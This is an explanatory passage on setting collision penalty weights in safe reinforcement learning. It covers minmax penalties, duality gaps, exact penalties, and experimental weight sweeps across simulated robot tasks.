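The result is negative, so a value of −4 means a penalty of 4. D is the *diameter* of the environment, the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. C is its *controllability*. For each pair of different policies, there is a state from which their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. According to the paper, C is 1 in a predictable environment and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance and less on the agent's actions.

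The argument works if the definition of C is changed to cover only pairs of policies that differ in safety. Under the current definition, if a building has two equally safe routes, the policies that use them have the same probability of ending safely, so C would be 0 and the formula would be undefined.

With that repair, the formula is a cautious version of the threshold ΔR/p. A risky policy can gain at most about (R_MAX − R_MIN)·D points over a safer one before the episode ends, and it raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least C in the state where the two differ most. Dividing the largest possible gain by the smallest possible increase in risk gives a penalty that is large enough for any pair of policies. The formula therefore gives a larger penalty for a building with long routes, which has a large D, and for a robot with unreliable steering, which has a small C.

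Nangue Tasse's group illustrate the formula with a chain of four states. The agent starts in one state and must pass through a middle state to reach the goal. An unsafe state is also one step from the start. The agent loses 1 point per step. The safe action leads to the middle state with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state with probability p, and the other action swaps these probabilities. From the middle state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − p on each step and otherwise stays there.

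At p = 0, the agent loses 2 points on the way to the goal. If entering the unsafe state loses only the usual 1 point, the best policy goes straight there because that ends the episode sooner. A penalty above 2 prevents this. For other values of p below 0.5, D stays at 2 and C equals 1 − 2p, so the formula gives a penalty of 2/(1 − 2p). In the chain itself, the safe action becomes best once the penalty exceeds 1 + 1/(1 − p), the average loss on a route through the middle state.

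| Chance of the wrong move (p) | Controllability (C) | Minmax penalty from the formula | Penalty the chain actually needs | Unsafe endings under the safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.11 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 | 40% |

#### The theorem and its second half

The 2023 theorem states that, for any task rewards, the best policy is as safe as possible if the penalty is larger than the formula's value, and unsafe if the penalty is smaller. The second claim is wrong as stated, as this chain shows. At p = 0.25 the formula gives 4, but the safe action is best with a penalty of only 3. For any task rewards between −1 and 0, a penalty of about 2.83 is enough to make the safe action best in this chain.

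The failure is most obvious where the safe goal is also the quickest to reach. Suppose a robot is one step from its goal, and the only other route is a one-way ramp that leads into a stairwell at the second step. The robot loses 1 point per step, and the allowed rewards run from −1 to 0. D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 2. With a penalty of 1.5, the robot loses 1 point by going to the goal and 2.5 by taking the ramp. It therefore goes to the goal, although its best policy is unsafe according to the theorem.

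The proof goes wrong in the step that introduces C. That step multiplies by the safe policy's probability of an unsafe ending minus another policy's. This difference is zero or negative, but the next line treats it as positive.

A later version of *ROSARL*, a 2024 conference poster, corrects the claim. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that gives safe behaviour regardless of the task rewards, and uses D and C only to set lower and upper bounds on it. It also states that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method is always fast. The original formula therefore gives a penalty that is large enough but can be several times larger than necessary.

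#### Learning the penalty during training

Calculating D and C exactly requires knowing every policy, so the group use a shortcut. Many learning algorithms already estimate the *value* of each state, the return the agent can expect from there. The program records the lowest and highest values seen so far, V_MIN and V_MAX, along with the lowest reward. When the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives V_MIN − V_MAX, or the lowest reward if that is lower. V_MIN − V_MAX replaces (R_MIN − R_MAX)·D, and the program treats C as 1. Chance accidents lower the value estimates, so the penalty still grows in an unpredictable environment.

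*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) uses the most recent version of this procedure as its main method. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values, and the designer has no new setting to tune. If the designer doubled every task reward, the estimates and the penalty would roughly double too, whereas a weight copied from another environment would stay the same.

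One experiment in *ROSARL* uses a small grid with a goal, a wall and a square of lava. The robot gains 1 point at the goal and loses 0.1 at every step. At each step there is a fixed chance, called the *slip probability*, that a random action replaces the one the robot chose. Nangue Tasse's group trained robots at slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the learned penalty was larger at higher slip probabilities. The map and the task rewards stayed the same, so the change in dynamics alone produced the different penalties.

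The failure rate also rose with the slip probability, because the robot starts beside the lava and sometimes slips into it whatever it does. A high collision rate is therefore poor evidence that the penalty was too small. The group also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5 at a slip probability of 0.25. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

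The paper's larger test used a simulated robot in Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks from OpenAI. In the version used, hitting a hazard ended the episode. The failure rate stayed fairly high with a standard algorithm and with two methods for the constrained problem whose cost limit was set to zero. Adding the learned penalty to the standard algorithm greatly reduced failures but also lowered the return. In another Safety Gym task, with one large obstacle to drive around, the slip probability had little effect on failures or returns.

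The results were weaker when the episode continued after a collision, as it does in the original version of the first task. The theory does not cover this case. The robot with the learned penalty still collided less during training than the others, but it struggled to earn rewards while avoiding hazards. The method also only minimizes collisions, so it cannot deliver a chosen rate. In environment C it would make the robot take the detour on every trip, even if the company would accept one collision in 200.

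### The true cost of a collision

An economist could defend using w = 120 in all four environments. Suppose one point is worth a dollar and a collision does $120 of harm, counting everyone's losses. In B the shortcut earns an extra $6 and does $2.40 of harm on average, so the robot should take it. In A it earns only an extra $2 for the same harm, so the robot should not. In D each trip earns $10 and does at least $12 of harm, so the robot should stay parked. On this view, w depends only on the harm a collision does, so it should be the same in every building, and collision rates should differ because preventing a collision costs more in some places than in others.

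Requiring the same collision rate everywhere would lose the company money in both buildings compared with keeping the weight at 120. Under a rule of exactly one collision per 100 trips, the robot in B would take the detour on half of its trips and give up $300 to prevent one $120 collision. In A, it would take the shortcut on half of its trips, which would gain $100 but cause one $120 collision.

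Knox and colleagues similarly regard the true reward as part of the task's definition, so it should not change to suit the policy an agent has learned so far. If every term in the reward measures a real outcome and has the correct weight, accepting a little more of one harm for a benefit elsewhere can leave people better off overall. They suggest expressing rewards in money, which would give the weight a meaning outside any one simulator.

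Governments reason this way about transport. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* sets a standard value for preventing a death, which analysts apply to regulations and investments across the country. The department does not adjust the value from road to road to equalize death rates.

The argument holds for a collision penalty under four conditions. The designer must have estimated w from the harm collisions do, rather than tuning it until a robot behaved well. The rest of the reward must measure real outcomes in the same unit. The average collision must do about as much harm in the new environment as in the old one. Finally, the program must apply the penalty as intended, without the hidden losses or gains that come from ending an episode early.

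A hospital may require its robots to stay below a certain collision rate, no matter how much this reduces deliveries. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty turns this requirement into a preference that training can trade away. It also makes the requirement easier to relax without anyone noticing, because lowering a weight, unlike raising a stated limit, looks like ordinary tuning.

### When the true-cost argument fails

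Most weights do not come from an estimate of harm. In the survey by Knox and colleagues, all eight research teams that explained how they designed their driving rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The resulting weights are implausible as measures of harm, because even under the strictest reward examined in detail, a crash rate about 2,000 times that estimated for a drunk teenage driver is acceptable.

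A designer in environment A who wants no collisions might try weights of 40, 80 and 120, and keep 120 because the robot takes the detour only at that weight. This result shows only that the detour loses between 80 and 120 points for each collision it prevents in A. Nobody has judged a collision to be as bad as losing 120 points. When the company uses the same weight in B, the robot has two collisions per 100 trips. The economist's defence does not apply here, because the designer's aim was zero collisions, and achieving that in B would require a weight above 300.

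The company's reaction to the collisions in B can show which kind of weight it is using. If it would accept them because preventing them would mean giving up too much, it is treating w as the true cost of a collision. If it would raise w until they stopped, it was using the weight only to reach a safety level.

Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned by trial and error may suit only the setting where the designer tested it, and that the result also depends on the learning algorithm and on how long each test agent trained. They suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the test agents. The final agent may then discover risks that increase its reward but that the test agents never found.

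#### Changes in the reward unit

A weight that once accurately reflected the harm of a collision stops doing so when the value of a point changes. If the team in B scales every reward term except the collision penalty down to a tenth, the shortcut gains 0.6 points and the threshold falls from 300 to 30. At w = 120 the robot now takes the detour, although the building and the harm of a collision are the same as before.

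The unit of progress can also change while the code stays the same. Knox and colleagues consider a progress reward equal to the share of the route completed, so every successful trip gives 1 point in total. With w = 100, the collision penalties cancel the progress reward at one collision per 100 trips. That is one collision every 10 km in a building with 100-metre routes, but one every 100 km in a building with 1 km routes. Each metre of progress gives a tenth of the reward in the second building, so the same penalty is ten times stricter per kilometre.

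Expressing the penalty in money reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the department raises the value of a statistical life as prices and real incomes grow. Knox and colleagues cited $11.6 million for 2020, and Acharya (2024) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. A penalty still based on the 2020 value would be almost a fifth too low.

#### Collisions of different severity

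The basic penalty is the same whether the robot brushes a cardboard box or knocks over a patient. A single weight can therefore represent only the average harm of a collision, which depends on what the robot can hit and how fast it is moving.

Official estimates of the cost of a road injury vary widely with its severity. *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars* gives costs for five levels of injury and for death: $17,500 for a minor injury, about $510,000 for an injury at the third level and about $6.3 million for a death. One death therefore costs as much as about 361 minor injuries. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US regulator of trucks and buses, still values the lost quality of life at each level as a fraction of the value of a statistical life.

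Suppose that on slow streets one injury collision in 1,000 is fatal and the rest cause one minor injury each. The average harm per injury collision is about $23,800 at the 2009 values. If one in 100 is fatal on faster roads, the average is about $80,500. A weight that was right for the slow streets would be too low by a factor of 3.4 on the faster roads, even if the reward was in dollars in both places.

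The people at risk can also differ between environments. Knox and colleagues note that how a drive should be scored depends on whom it affects, including passengers, pedestrians and nearby residents, and that this changes from one region to another. A company might count only repair bills when it sets the weight for a warehouse without staff. If it then used the same weight in a hospital, it would leave out the most important harm, which is injury to people.

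A designer can account for severity by having c measure the estimated harm of each collision instead of counting collisions. A fixed weight is then more likely to transfer, but someone has to estimate the harm of every kind of contact in each new environment. The parts of the reward also must not overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, which counts the damage to the car twice.

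The learned Minmax penalty does not solve this problem, because it treats every unsafe state as equally bad. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse et al.) acknowledges that breaking a vase should count for less than hitting a baby. It suggests multiplying the learned penalty by a weight for each degree of danger, but the designer would then again have to choose weights.

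## Why collision rates jump as the weight changes

A company that uses its robot in only one building doesn't need a weight that transfers, but it still has to find one that gives an acceptable collision rate there. If training finds the best policy every time, a higher weight never leads to more collisions, but the number of collisions it will prevent is much harder to predict. Doubling the weight may change nothing, while raising it by half a per cent may stop the robot from leaving its dock.

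### Why a higher weight cannot add collisions

Take two weights, w₁ and a larger one, w₂. Let policy 1 be the best at w₁, with return R₁ and C₁ expected collisions, and let policy 2 be the best at w₂, with R₂ and C₂. At its own weight, each policy does at least as well as the other:

R₁ − w₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − w₁C₂

R₂ − w₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − w₂C₁

Adding the two lines cancels the returns and leaves

(w₂ − w₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0

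Since w₂ is larger than w₁, C₂ cannot be larger than C₁. The same two inequalities show that the policy loses between w₁ and w₂ points of task return per collision prevented. They don't limit how many collisions raising the weight prevents, which could be none or all of them.

The proof assumes that collisions count the same in the penalty as they do for the company, and discounting can break this assumption. With γ = 0.99, two collisions at step 100 add only 0.73 times as much to the penalty as one immediate collision. Suppose one policy returns 10 points before the penalty and has one collision at the start, and the only other policy returns 9 points and has two collisions at step 100. Raising the weight past about 3.7 makes the second policy better, which doubles the number of collisions.

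The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy. When it does not, a heavier penalty can come with more collisions, as happened with Honda and colleagues' track car.

### Steps and unreachable collision rates

A policy is *deterministic* if it always takes the same action in the same state. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and at every weight at least one of them is optimal. A policy's penalised return, plotted against the weight w, is a straight line that falls more steeply the more collisions the policy has. The agent does best by following the policy with the highest line, so its behaviour stays the same until another policy's line crosses above that one.

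In the invented warehouse, the lines are 500 − 5w for fast driving, 400 − w for careful driving and 0 for staying parked. The highest line is fast driving below a weight of 25, careful driving between 25 and 400, and staying parked above 400.

| Weight | Best policy | Collisions per shift | Parcels per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Fast | 5 | 50 |
| 26 | Careful | 1 | 40 |
| 399 | Careful | 1 | 40 |
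| 401 | Parked | 0 | 0 |

Raising the collision penalty weight from 24 to 26 prevents four out of five collisions. Increasing it another fifteenfold prevents no more, and adding two points beyond that stops all deliveries. A designer who tried weights of 50, 100 and 200 would see the same behaviour each time and could easily conclude that the weight hardly matters.

Some policies do not have the highest penalised return at any weight. Suppose the robot could also drive at a moderate speed, delivering 43 parcels with 3 collisions, for a penalised return of 430 − 3w. Moderate driving comes closest to the highest return at w = 25, where it scores 355 and fast and careful driving both score 375. If the company allows three collisions per shift, moderate driving is the best of the four policies, but no weight will produce it.

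Environment A, with its risky shortcut and safe detour, has a similar gap. The robot always takes the shortcut when w is below 100 and never takes it when w is above 100. A company that accepts one collision per 100 trips would want the robot to take the shortcut on half of its trips. At exactly w = 100, the average penalty cancels the 2 points that the shortcut gains, so taking it on half of the trips is optimal, but so is taking it on any other share of them. A robot trained at that weight could therefore have anywhere from zero to two collisions per 100 trips.

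The shape of the return-cost frontier determines where these jumps occur. At a corner, a range of weights gives the same policy. Along a straight stretch, every point is optimal at the same weight, so a tiny change around that weight moves the agent from one end to the other. The speed model in the previous section has a smoothly curved frontier, so its collision rate changes gradually with the weight.

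### A continuous choice with only extreme results

Jumps can occur even when the agent has a continuous range of options. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues adapted from earlier work, the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so as to

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε

For a robot, x could measure how boldly it drives, with cos x as the reward it loses through caution and sin x as its collision risk. Bolder driving loses less reward but adds risk, so if the risk can be at most ε, the best choice is the boldest one allowed, x = arcsin ε. With ε = 0.5, x = π/6 and the robot loses 0.866 in reward.

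If a weight w replaces the limit, the problem becomes minimising cos x + w·sin x. The second derivative, −cos x − w·sin x, is negative between x = 0 and x = π/2, so the curve is an arch and its lowest point must be at one end. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. A weight below 1 therefore gives the maximum risk, and a weight above 1 gives no risk. At exactly 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives a risk of 0.5.

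Setting the weight to the slope of the frontier does not help. At a risk of 0.5, the slope is about 0.577. With that weight, the curve is flat at x = π/6, but that point is the top of the arch and so the worst choice available.

In the speed model, each extra collision added less return than the one before, so beyond some speed, driving faster was no longer worthwhile. Here each extra bit of risk adds more return than the last, so if any risk is worth taking at a given weight, the maximum risk is best.

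A suitable weight can be difficult to find even when one exists. Ramirez and colleagues also trained a simple classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Raising the weight ten-thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 1, increased this average only from 50% to 54%. The next weight they tried, 2.15, raised it to 75%. They accept that a finer search might well find a weight that hits the target.

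### The zero duality gap

A well-known theorem seems to contradict the cosine example. For any weight w, let

G(w) = the highest value of J_R(π) − w·(J_C(π) − d) over all policies π

For a policy that respects the limit d, the term in brackets is zero or negative, so the policy's score is at least as high as its return. G(w) is therefore at least as high as the best return possible within the limit. The lowest value of G(w) over all weights is the tightest of these upper bounds, and the amount by which it exceeds that best return is the *duality gap*. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit.

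Their proof describes a policy by its *occupation measure*, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. By an established result, any mixture of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy. Mixing the measures of two policies equally therefore gives a third policy whose return and cost are exactly halfway between theirs. As a result, the frontier never dips below the straight line between two of its points, which closes the gap.

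In environment A, a limit of one collision per 100 trips means d = 0.01. With points measured relative to the detour, G(w) is 2 − 0.01w up to a weight of 100 and 0.01w above it. Its lowest value is 1, at w = 100. Taking the shortcut on half of all trips also gains an average of 1 point per trip, so the gap is zero.

The mixed policies usually have to act at random in some states, which the cosine example does not allow. Suppose the robot could choose x = π/2 with probability ε and x = 0 otherwise. Its average risk would be ε and its average loss 1 − ε. At ε = 0.5 it would lose 0.5, compared with 0.866 for the best single value of x. The difference, 0.366, equals the duality gap of the original problem. In the warehouse, driving fast on half of the shifts and carefully on the others averages three collisions and 45 parcels per shift, two parcels more than moderate driving.

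### When the right weight does not identify the policy

The theorem shows that some weight gives the correct best *return*, but finding a policy that achieves that return within the limit is a separate problem. In environment A, the frontier between the detour and the shortcut is a straight line with a slope of 100, so a weight of 100 is correct for every limit between zero and two collisions per 100 trips. The agent therefore cannot determine from the weight which of those limits the company wants.

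Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, at the right weight, every optimal policy for the constrained problem is also optimal for the weighted problem, but other policies may tie with them. Ties are unavoidable when every optimal policy for the constrained problem involves random choices, because a problem with a fixed weight always has a deterministic solution as well.

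One example is a patrol robot that moves between a base and two sites. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can do this by choosing between its two options with equal probability at every step, which gives each place a third of its time.

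Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed number of points for each step at a site. If both sites are worth less than 1 point per step, the robot spends half of its time at the base, the most it can, and the sites cannot both get their third. If one site is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the robot stays there permanently. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy has the same return, so even these correct weights do not lead the agent to the right one.

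Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting the weights while the trained robot is working. The robot switches between policies that each fail the requirements on their own, but its behavior over time satisfies them on average. In environment A, a weight that moved back and forth across 100 would make the robot alternate between the shortcut and the detour.

### Policies that cannot mix

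A company may want its robot to take the same route every time. In environment A, only the detour then meets a limit of one collision per 100 trips, and the robot earns 1 point less per trip than it would by mixing routes. The duality gap is therefore 1 point instead of zero.

The form of the policy can have the same effect. Paternain and colleagues point out that neural-network policies usually output only an average action and sometimes a spread around it. At a fork with the shortcut 30 degrees to the left and the detour 30 degrees to the right, a robot that mixes the routes needs steering angles clustered around both directions. A bell curve centred between them would mostly steer it into the wall.

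Paternain and colleagues proved that the loss is small if the policy class can closely imitate any policy. Their bound is proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε here measures the largest error in the action probabilities in any state. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies ε by 100. The bound also increases with the weight needed to meet the limit, so it is weaker where the frontier is steep.

The researchers tested this in a grid world with two bridges. The agent lost 1 point per step until it reached a goal worth 10, and the shortest route crossed an unsafe bridge that it had to avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the best route exactly for each weight, the gap nearly disappeared. They then made the policy coarser by treating each group of squares as a single state. The gap widened as the groups grew, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

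Uncertainty about the environment can also reopen the duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies agents that must perform well under the worst of several possible sets of transition probabilities. In its example, the best policy switches from one extreme to the other at a single weight, and the gap is positive. The gap disappears when there is only one possible set. Mixing is harder under uncertainty because a policy that reproduces a mixture under one set of probabilities may not reproduce it under another.

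### Penalising only the excess

An ordinary penalty applies to every collision, including those that the company is willing to accept. A designer can instead penalise only the amount by which expected collisions exceed the limit:

maximise J_R(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d)

Optimisation textbooks call this an *exact penalty*, because with a large enough κ its solutions are exactly those of the constrained problem. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, give a short proof for problems with a suitably curved frontier. Let w* be the weight at which G(w) is lowest, known as the *Lagrange multiplier* of the limit, and let R* be the best return within the limit. When the duality gap is zero, every policy satisfies

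J_R(π) − w*·(J_C(π) − d) ≤ R*

If a policy exceeds the limit and κ is larger than w*, replacing w* with κ lowers the left side further. The policy then scores below R*, which is the score of the best policy within the limit because that policy incurs no penalty.

In environment A, any κ above 100 makes the robot use the shortcut on exactly half of its trips. Each extra shortcut gains the robot 2 points with no penalty until shortcuts make up half of the trips, after which the penalty outweighs the gain. The next table compares the two kinds of penalty at a weight of 500, with a limit of one collision per 100 trips.

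| Environment | κ has to exceed | Ordinary penalty of 500 | Penalty of 500 on the excess | Collisions per 100 trips with the excess penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Always the detour | Shortcut on half of the trips | 1 |
| B | 300 | Always the detour | Shortcut on half of the trips | 1 |
| C | 0 | Always the detour | Always the shortcut | 0.5 |

Setting κ to 500 works in all three buildings, whereas no ordinary weight achieves these results. The designer still needs to know that 500 is large enough. If the shortcut in another building gained 12 points at the same 2% risk, κ would have to exceed 600. At 500, the robot would always take that shortcut and collide, on average, twice per 100 trips.

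Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used this penalty in an algorithm called P3O. Their theorem also allows κ to equal the multiplier, but that condition is slightly too weak. At equality in environment A (κ = 100), every share of shortcuts from one half up ties for the best score.

The collision rate also depends on the penalty's shape. Squaring the excess makes the penalty for a small violation very small, so the robot always exceeds the limit a little. In environment A, a squared penalty with κ = 10,000 gives 1.5 collisions per 100 trips, and κ = 100,000 gives 1.05. The rate would equal the limit of 1 only with an infinite weight.

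If the limit is zero, every collision counts as excess, and an ordinary penalty can already be exact, as in the predictable systems that Massiani and colleagues studied. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not cover this case because it requires a policy strictly below the limit, and no policy can have fewer than zero collisions. When collisions depend on chance, a finite weight may not be enough. In the speed model, the slope of the frontier grows without bound as collisions approach zero, so the robot still moves and occasionally collides at any finite weight.

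Expected collisions are a property of the whole policy, so a designer cannot simply subtract the excess from the reward at each step. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalise individual episodes whose total exceeds the limit. They prove that the resulting policy meets the limit on average if the weight is at least

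(R_free − R_strict)/φ

Here R_free is the best return without a limit, and R_strict is the best return of a policy that stays within the limit in every episode. φ is the limit minus the largest expected cost that any policy can accumulate from episodes within the limit. All three quantities depend on the environment. If some policy can reach the limit exactly in every episode, φ is zero and the formula gives no finite weight. The result guarantees only that the policy meets the limit, so the policy may be more cautious than necessary.

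Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error of their approximation grows in proportion to κ, so choosing a huge κ to be safe has drawbacks. A smaller κ is hard to choose because the multiplier it has to exceed is unknown. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) warn in *CSPO* that badly tuned penalty factors lead to overcautious policies or persistent violations. Zhang and colleagues found that rescaling the reward and cost signals to a standard range let one fixed κ work well across their tasks. Rescaling removes differences in units, but the rescaled problems can still have different multipliers.

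Milosevic and colleagues later compared P3O with other algorithms on eight simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. The average final cost under P3O ranged from 4.2 to 40.9 and exceeded the limit in two tasks. Under their own exact-penalty method, it ranged from 1.2 to 53.4 and also exceeded the limit in two tasks. In a task where a small racing car drives in circles, P3O had a cost of 13.1 but earned a return of only 0.9, while Constrained Policy Optimization earned a return of 29.8 at a cost of 23.1.

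## What experiments with different weights have found

To find out how much a penalty weight matters, researchers run a sweep, training the same kind of agent from scratch many times and changing only the weight. A sweep in one environment shows how return and cost respond to the weight there. A sweep that uses the same weights in several environments also tests transfer, because readers can check how the best weight in one environment did in the others.

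Many of these experiments penalise something other than collisions, such as moving too fast or straining a motor. The agent still has to trade reward against a weighted cost, but the results are weaker evidence of how often a robot will hit things.

### The best weight in eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues ran their sweep on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated safety tests. In four navigation tasks, the same small robot circles, drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes an object, and it is penalized for touching certain areas or objects. In the other four, simulated walking and hopping robots are rewarded for moving forward quickly and penalized for exceeding a speed limit. The researchers tested 25 weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs per weight on each task and 35 million steps per run, for a total of 2,000 runs. They used another 480 runs to train new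 agents at weights picked from the sweep and compare them with two methods that adjust the weight automatically.

A plain sweep would mix up two effects, because the best weight depends on the units of reward as well as on the environment. Spoor and colleagues removed most of the first effect by rescaling. Training changes a neural network's parameters in small steps. Let g_R be the gradient of the return, the direction in which the return rises fastest, and g_C the gradient of the cost. Each step then follows

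(g_R − w·(|g_R|/|g_C|)·g_C) / (1 + w)

where |g| is the length of a gradient. The ratio of lengths makes the two gradients equally long before the weight applies, so at w = 1 reward and cost pull equally hard in every task. Doubling every reward would double the length of the step without changing its direction.

The best weight still varied. The table shows the weight that Spoor and colleagues picked for each cost limit and the average cost of the new agents they trained with it.

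| Task | Strict limit | Weight | Cost | Loose limit | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 3.9 | 25 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 8.5 | 25 | 2.31 | 25.5 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 11.4 | 25 | 4.33 | 14.1 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 11.9 | 25 | 0.73 | 28.1 |
| Hopper (speed) | 25 | 1.11 | 6.3 | 400 | 0.07 | 429 |
| Walker2d (speed) | 25 | 1.19 | 3.0 | 400 | 0.53 | 410 |
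| HalfCheetah (speed) | 25 | 1.70 | 4.8 | 400 | 0.79 | 284 |
| Ant (speed) | 25 | 1.28 | 0.5 | 400 | 0.61 | 506 |

At a cost limit of 25, the navigation tasks needed weights from 0.73 to 4.33, a sixfold range for the same robot. Cost fell as the weight rose in every task. A designer who tuned the weight for pushing and reused it for pressing buttons would therefore probably exceed the limit, and one who did the reverse would get a robot more cautious than the limit requires. The weight needed also depended heavily on the limit; for the one-legged Hopper, loosening the limit from 25 to 400 reduced the weight to a sixteenth, slightly below the range of the sweep.

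A constant w corresponds to a changing number of reward points per unit of cost, because the ratio of gradient lengths changes during training. A designer therefore could not copy these weights into an ordinary penalty. With exact gradients, reward and cost could cancel out only at w = 1, because at any other weight one of the weighted gradients is always longer than the other. Real gradients are noisy estimates, which probably explains why other weights also produced intermediate behaviour. The sweep shows that no single weight suits every task, even with the units removed.

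### How sharply behaviour changes

Spoor and colleagues used the same runs to measure the return-cost frontier for each task. In the circle task, return climbs steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then hardly rises. In the button task, the slope is roughly constant. Hopper's frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

The last shape should not occur if training always finds the best policy, because when policies can mix behaviours at random, the true frontier cannot get steeper as the cost rises. Hopper's curve must therefore partly reflect imperfect training, or the smoothing the researchers applied to ten rather different runs per weight.

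A weight picked from such a curve does not reliably give the intended cost, even in the task it came from. In the circle task, the weights chosen for cost limits of 25 and 10 gave nearly the same cost, 4.75 and 3.91. All four speed-limited robots stayed far below a limit of 25, but Ant's return suffered badly, averaging −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697 between runs. In the button task, the cost was 14.1 against a limit of 25, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to the smoothing of the measured curve.

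In one experiment with a simulated drone, only a narrow range of weights was useful. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used only recorded flights to train the drone to fly in a circle within a safe zone. They tried five fixed weights between 0 and 5 at each of three cost limits. The paper labels the weights by number instead of giving their values at each limit, but it includes an example set and a rule that makes the middle weights smaller as the limit loosens. The weights below are estimates based on that rule, and the costs are the published ratios multiplied by the limits.

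| Estimated weight | Cost per episode | Reward (normalised) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 0.90 |
| 0.27 | 88 | 0.87 |
| 0.33 | 87 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 83 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 75 | 0.82 |
| 0.74 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 1.12 | 12 | 0.55 |
| 1.34 | 3 | 0.52 |
| 1.65 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 2.50 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 5.00 | 0 | 0.39 to 0.42 |

Results from three sets of runs are consistently ordered, which supports the estimates. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 removes less than a tenth of the cost, while raising it from 0.6 to 1.12 removes most of it. Meeting a cost limit of 40 requires a weight between 0.74 and 1.12, and meeting a limit of 5 requires one between 1.12 and 1.34. An eightfold difference in the limit therefore corresponds to less than a doubling of the weight. A designer who tried only 0.5 and 2.5 would find that the penalty does little to keep the drone in the safe zone at the lower weight and that the drone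 never leaves the zone at the higher one.

Doubling the penalty weight from 2.5 to 5 prevents no additional collisions, but it lowers the reward. Once a policy causes no collisions, a heavier penalty should not change which policy is best, so the drop in reward probably comes from training.

### Carrying a weight to another task

The clearest test of transfer, and one of the oldest, is in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018). Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor trained six simulated robots to move while keeping their average motor torque below 25%, which would prolong the life of the motors. They tried fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 on each robot. For the four-legged Ant, 0.1 was best because it met the limit and kept 77% of the return earned without a penalty. The table shows the results of using 0.1 on the other five robots.

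| Robot | Torque, no penalty | Torque at 0.1 | Return, no penalty | Return at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 36.7% | 16.6% | 1,313 | 1,012 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 15.7% | 2,611 | 866 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 13.6% | 3,364 | 824 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 13.9% | 2,990 | −0.4 |
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 32.8% | 94 | 17 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 28.5% | 617 | 1,152 |

Ant's penalty weight worked badly in most of the other tasks. Hopper met the limit but lost two thirds of its return. Walker2d had met the limit without any penalty, so the weight cut its return by three quarters for no benefit. HalfCheetah earned nothing, and a weight of 0.1 was enough to cause that, yet Swimmer and Humanoid stayed over the limit. Tessler and colleagues concluded that a coefficient that works well in one task can fail catastrophically in another.

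Tessler and colleagues tested weights at least a factor of a thousand apart, so some value between them might have suited several robots. They also did not correct for differences in the scale of the robots' rewards. Those differences could explain part of the failure here, which was not possible in Spoor and colleagues' sweep.

Another comparison keeps the robot fixed and changes the task. In their main experiments, Chemingui and colleagues let the algorithm choose repeatedly among several weights during training, up to a preset maximum. With a maximum of 2 and a cost limit of 5, a rolling ball and a small car both stayed well within the limit when running along a corridor. When circling inside a safe zone, the ball exceeded the limit sevenfold and the car eightfold. A maximum of 5 kept both robots within the limit in both tasks. Because the algorithm also trained with weights below the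 maximum, these experiments tested ranges of weights rather than fixed weights. They show that the same range can be ample for a robot in one task and far too weak for that robot in another.

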